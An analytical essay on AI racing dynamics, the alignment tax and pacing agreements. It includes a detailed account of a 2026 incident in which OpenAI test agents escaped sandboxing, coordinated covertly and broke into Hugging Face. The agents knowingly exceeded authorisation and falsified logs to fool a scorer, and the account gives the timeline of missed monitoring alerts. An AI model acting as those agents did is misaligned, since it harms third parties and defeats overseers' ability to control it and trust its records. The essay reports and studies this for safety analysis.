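| 4 months | 600 | 640 |
| 7 months | 300 | 370 |

A three-month difference in the buffer matters far more than the alignment tax, and doubling the rate of repair would help more than either. Finding another thousand flaws would not protect anybody until the first thousand were dealt with, unless some of the new ones were more urgent.

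The earlier example based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model left the attacker with only one usable flaw because the model counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. If the attack comes when the defender has repaired only half of the 90 flaws it found, the attacker has 5.5 usable flaws. The tax raises that to about 6.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. As a result, much more is known about this intrusion than about most others.

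The agents used OpenAI's own compute, so they didn't have to buy or steal chips. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents pooled computing power across test runs that should have been separate.

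This is a problem for any argument that starts from the ratio of defenders' resources to attackers'. OpenAI's chips would normally count as the careful side's, but the attackers were using some of them, and for several days nobody in charge knew. If the danger is a developer's own AI system, that system's share of the world's compute depends on how much the developer lets it use, and a larger developer can give it more.

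The defenders did not get the capability first either. Most of the attack came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Pilz, Heim and Brown were right that a company with a great deal of compute would develop the capability first. But OpenAI's agents were using it on Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was still measuring it, so Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer.

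### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had several earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The dates below come from the two companies' accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
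| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but those on call decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals a serious compromise, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and removed an intruder |
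| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and starts to contain them |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports shutting down all work involving that family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI began to contain the agents nearly eight weeks after a team had seen them misbehave, 23 days after the first of the three alerts and 12 days after they got back onto the internet. Finding every running copy took another nine days. The managers who handled the 5 July alert didn't know about the agents' message board, or how much it mattered, although colleagues had seen messages on it in May.

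In early July, OpenAI removed the shared passwords, blocked the known route and told the maker of the affected software about the flaw within about a day. The agents then found another flaw in the same software and rebuilt their message board. On 19 July they also used a publicly known flaw on one of OpenAI's machines, where a routine repair was still outstanding. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, yet its fast repairs did not stop an attacker that could keep looking for flaws.

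The intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, over a weekend, according to the company's technical timeline. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. It removed the intruders, closed the flaws they had used to get in and rebuilt the affected machines. It is less clear how much of the attack the company stopped, because METR found that the agents' activity was already winding down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and couldn't say why so many had ended at once.

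Neither company could have dealt with the whole problem alone. Hugging Face could remove the agents, but it didn't know whose they were and had no means or legal right to switch them off at OpenAI. OpenAI could do that, but didn't know what the agents had done. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The link emerged three days later, when OpenAI passed on stolen passwords it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

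Two firms might have saved several days by comparing their findings sooner, and extra compute could not have replaced that exchange. Defenders' combined compute would matter more if they routinely shared what they saw.

### What the defenders could see

Defenders normally have better data than attackers. They can read all their own code, they know what ordinary traffic looks like, and they keep records of earlier attacks. An intruder usually has to work much of this out from the outside.

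Hugging Face used its records well when intruders broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort through the company's security data to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and a pattern they picked out led to the discovery of the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. The agents took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

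OpenAI had even better data, since it could read the attacking agents' reasoning. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards it runs on customers' use of its models would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own claim, made after the fact. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to these tests, the only place where its most dangerous model was running. If the claim is right, it had already developed the safeguards it needed.

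OpenAI could easily have afforded to look earlier, because reading everything costs little by the standards of these companies. METR estimates that the outside investigators used about $400,000 of computing services, which OpenAI supplied without charge. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI's own investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and at that rate it would spend as much as the investigation cost in between about forty minutes and two and a half hours.

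The analysis may not have been reliable. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many for three people to read, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

The attackers also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run a different command. They also altered some logs, though the investigators found no sign that they had changed the original records from which the transcripts came. The falsifications METR found were all small and easy to spot. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a more capable system trying to hide from people might falsify records better. A defender's advantage in data therefore depends on keeping at least one record that the attacker can't access.

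### When safeguards stop the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The analysis required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The attackers did not face these blocks because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models it was testing.

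So the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the logs, including the stolen passwords, on its own systems. GLM-5.2 is about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a defender restricted to it has roughly half as much to work with, a much larger handicap than a 10% tax. The restriction seems to have done little harm in this case, because reading a log is probably easier than breaking into a company, and an older model could read the logs in hours.

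A harder job, such as finding the next flaw before the attacker does, might have needed the better model. Programmes that give known defenders looser limits could help, if the defender joins before the emergency. But a criminal who poses as a defender, or steals a defender's account, gets the looser limits too. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they are attacked. It did not call for weaker safeguards on commercial models.

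That may be practical even for fairly small organisations. One commenter on the company's post said that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of work, though nobody in the discussion checked the claim. If it is roughly right, many organisations that could never afford to train a model can get enough compute to investigate an attack, but they can also get enough to run an open model without any safeguards. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July.

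## Whether racing makes developers drop the tax or share it

The earlier examples fix the alignment tax at 10% and apply it to only one side. In practice, developers choose how large a tax to accept. A developer that fears losing can cut its spending on safety, or rivals can agree that all of them will accept the tax. Either choice closes the gap between the careful side and its rival, but cutting safety leaves neither side careful.

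### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

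A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

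s = µ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build AI, each choosing a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Their choices depend on µ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety, and on enmity e, which runs from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, all teams take full precautions if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

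Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. At µ = 10, full safety means giving up a tenth of the highest possible capability, so this case most closely matches the 10% tax in the running example.

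| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When skill matters much more than risk-taking, most teams accept a small alignment tax in full. The exception is a race in which everyone can see that the two best teams are nearly equal in capability. The top two are more likely to be that close in a race of five teams than in a race of two. If teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

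In this model, a careful side that is ahead by nine to one would keep accepting the alignment tax, because full safety would take only 0.9 of its 9 units of capability and it leads by 8. The temptation to cut safety arises when competitors are nearly equal, as the leading AI companies are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods in which recklessness gains little.

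In the model, the race is a single decision and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A firm that expected others to suffer most of the damage would presumably be less careful than the formulas predict.

### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of compute affects the choice. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, which is Tullock's formula with m = 1. Safety depends on both kinds of spending:

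s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds against a disaster, X is the compute a developer spends on safety, p is its performance and A is a constant. Performance scales as the compute spent on it raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures what Jensen and colleagues call the safety tax. If θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in price lets every developer double both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, but if θ is 2, they fall by 29%. Falling chip prices could therefore make AI more dangerous even if no developer came to care less about safety. Canale found that some failures take proportionally less to correct as models grow, but those measurements don't establish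 which case applies to the most advanced systems.

A government or cloud provider could also subsidise one developer's compute. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can't compete, and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may do harm if it goes to the developer that expects to lose more from a disaster. Its competitor can respond by cutting its own safety, and the subsidised developer's extra safety spending may not make up for this. For many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less worried developer was better, because the more worried one did not cut its safety as much in response.

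Helping the careful side is therefore reliable only if the help is large enough to put that side far ahead. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove their results in general. They also assume that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. A developer that wanted better AI for its own sake might spend even a very large subsidy on speed.

### How unsafe habits spread

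The Anh Han and co-authors study which strategies survive if developers imitate whoever is doing best. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race to complete W rounds of work. Safe work costs more and takes longer. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, so they finish in W/s rounds, but each risks a disaster of its own. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses p_r for the probability that a developer who takes no precautions has such a disaster.

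A simplified calculation that counts only the final prize shows when safe work survives. It assumes that safe developers work at 90% of the unsafe speed, so s is 1.11, and it measures winnings per unit of time.

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each.
- An unsafe developer beats a safe one and gets 1.11 if it avoids a disaster. The safe one gets nothing.
- Two unsafe developers get 0.56 each if they avoid a disaster.

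Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 10%. But if half of all developers are safe and developers meet competitors at random, the safe ones average 0.25 and the unsafe ones 0.83 × (1 − p_r), so safe habits spread only if p_r is above 70%. Between 10% and 70%, everyone would gain if all developers worked safely, yet imitation leads them to work unsafely.

Lowering the tax hardly helps in a winner-take-all race. Even if safe work were only 1% slower, safe habits would spread only if the risk of disaster were at least about 67%, because the faster developer wins the whole prize, however small its lead. Technical research that shrinks the tax may therefore fail to keep developers careful. The threshold would be lower if a safe developer won the prize whenever its rival had a disaster, or if the two shared the market.

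Outsiders can also change developers' payoffs by penalising unsafe work or subsidising safe work. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of a later paper by Han's group, both measures reduce risk under some conditions, but penalties can also suppress useful innovation.

People behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier actions. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Companies answer to lawyers, investors and regulators, so the experiment is only weak evidence about them, but it suggests that a developer that is behind is the most likely to drop the tax.

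### One cautious developer, or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much less one developer can achieve alone than all of them can under a common rule. He models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Slower research leaves more time for safety work, but each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. In his main case, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together.

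| | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule | 69 for that company | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 69 | 6% |

The lone company achieves 27% of the reduction that all three would achieve by adopting the same pace. But by Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. If one company instead made a milder cut, reducing research from half of its compute to a tenth, its chance of winning would fall to about 19%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 68%.

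The percentages depend too much on assumed inputs to be taken literally. Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the unlimited common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research, so the model can't test whether competition explains how fast companies move.

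Gan also tests what happens if every company has to spend more on safety but can choose its own speed. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies respond by increasing research from half of their compute to three-quarters, which leaves nothing for customers. No real company could do that for long, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. It is plausible that they would speed up somewhat, since requiring safety work does not make arriving first less valuable.

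Contrary to most advice about dangerous technology, Gan finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. But he leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

All four models leave out much that was important in earlier sections. Their developers don't copy, steal or buy one another's technology, except in Gan's case of full publication, and nobody fights the winner or joins forces against it. Jensen and colleagues consider developers who disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, but real developers also disagree about whether the danger exists, and the more optimistic ones have less reason to accept the tax.

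### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's rules changed in the direction these models predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its AI models become more capable (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to how the leader behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

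A letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", pointed the other way, though a letter binds nobody. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He proposed three steps:

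1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess alignment during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

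Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

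Under the matching pledges, companies therefore share the burden of inspection but don't limit how fast they develop AI. Inspection could still make a limit possible later, because evaluators could tell each company whether its competitors have slowed down. A company that can't see what its competitors are doing has little reason to believe they have. But *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals may take more risks if they learn exactly how close they are in capability, so it matters whether evaluators report on compliance or on capability.

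Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. Amodei also argues that a tax can spread without any law. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

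Mowshowitz likes this method but doubts the strategy it is part of. Anthropic competes to build superintelligence so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages others to compete. He thinks those practices fall far short of what is needed, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

### What agreements and laws require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies than the evaluator pledges. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Its terms for each company are internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not mention speed.

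The companies set dates for some of this at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Missing these dates would not be illegal, though breaking a public promise to the president may hurt a company.

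Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal requirement, so the developers it covers can't drop them just because a competitor has. Of all these measures, it comes closest to the penalties in Han's models. But although an audit makes it riskier to be careless, it doesn't reduce the reward for being first.

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on what they call "super intelligence" and, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would take the dialogue further there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious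 incidents.

Bessent said after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Nothing in the dialogue obliges either country to slow down, and both have rejected the idea. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

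As of December 2026, the leading American developers have accepted some shared costs of inspection and audit, but none of these measures requires any of them to develop AI more slowly.

### A tax that every rival pays

If the same 10% tax on research speed applies to both sides in the growth equation, the race runs at 90% of its former pace. A nine-to-one lead that would have lasted nine years now lasts ten, and the same side wins. The tax creates no gap between them, and each side has 11% more time to find problems before reaching any given level of capability. This is why a developer that would refuse to accept the tax alone might support a law that imposed it on everyone.

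A rule that applies equally to all developers can still tax small ones more heavily. A $10 million audit would take 1% of a $1 billion budget and 10% of a $100 million budget. Small developers would fall behind large ones, and the law might reduce the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* treats having fewer competitors as an advantage in most cases, though customers might not consider it one.

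None of this helps against a rival that doesn't accept the tax. A coalition whose members all accept a 10% tax is at the same disadvantage against an outsider as a single developer who accepts it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably had too little money to matter, but one with a large budget or a stolen model might matter.

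The coalition can delay by no more than its time lead before the outsider catches up. In the running example, that is a little under thirteen months. One year of Amodei's "extra year or two" would use up nearly all of that lead, and two years would far exceed it. If the outsider were as close behind as the best open-weight models, the coalition would have about four months. It would have longer if the outsider mostly copied from it, because slowing the coalition would then slow the outsider as well. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guarding better against model theft and stopping unauthorised distillation.

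An unaligned AI system can't usefully join an agreement, and the people pursuing it would have the same handicap whether one company or every company accepted the tax. Pacing could help earlier by making such a system less likely to exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading developer. If a common rule had kept that developer's models less capable for another year, any that escaped would have been weaker, and alignment researchers would have had more time to prevent the escape.

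### Whether pacing hands over the lead

Critics of pacing start from the same premise as Han's model. If careful developers slow down and careless ones don't, the careless ones build the technology first, and the world gets the most dangerous version of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers and that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

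*Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate what a winner would gain, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the second claim is right, a country can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when choosing its own.

The disagreement also depends on how a rival would behave once it was ahead. Suppose that if both sides race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one side slows down, its rival wins but, with nobody close behind, takes enough care to reduce the chance of disaster to 20%. *Racing to the Precipice* uses e for the fraction of the value of winning that a side loses if its rival wins instead. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (1 − e/2) and slowing down is worth 0.8 × (1 − e), so slowing down is better if e is below about 0.55. If the rival would be just as reckless when ahead, leaving the chance of disaster at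 50%, slowing down is never better.

The experiment on falling behind gives some support to the hopeful case, since participants were less inclined to choose the unsafe option when they weren't losing. But it has little bearing on a rival that doesn't believe in the danger, which would have no reason to take more precautions when it is winning.

Another objection to letting the companies decide is that a leader gains if everyone behind it agrees to slow down, even if its fears are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Developers that are behind have reason to suspect a common rule written by the leader, and the rule depends most on their agreement.
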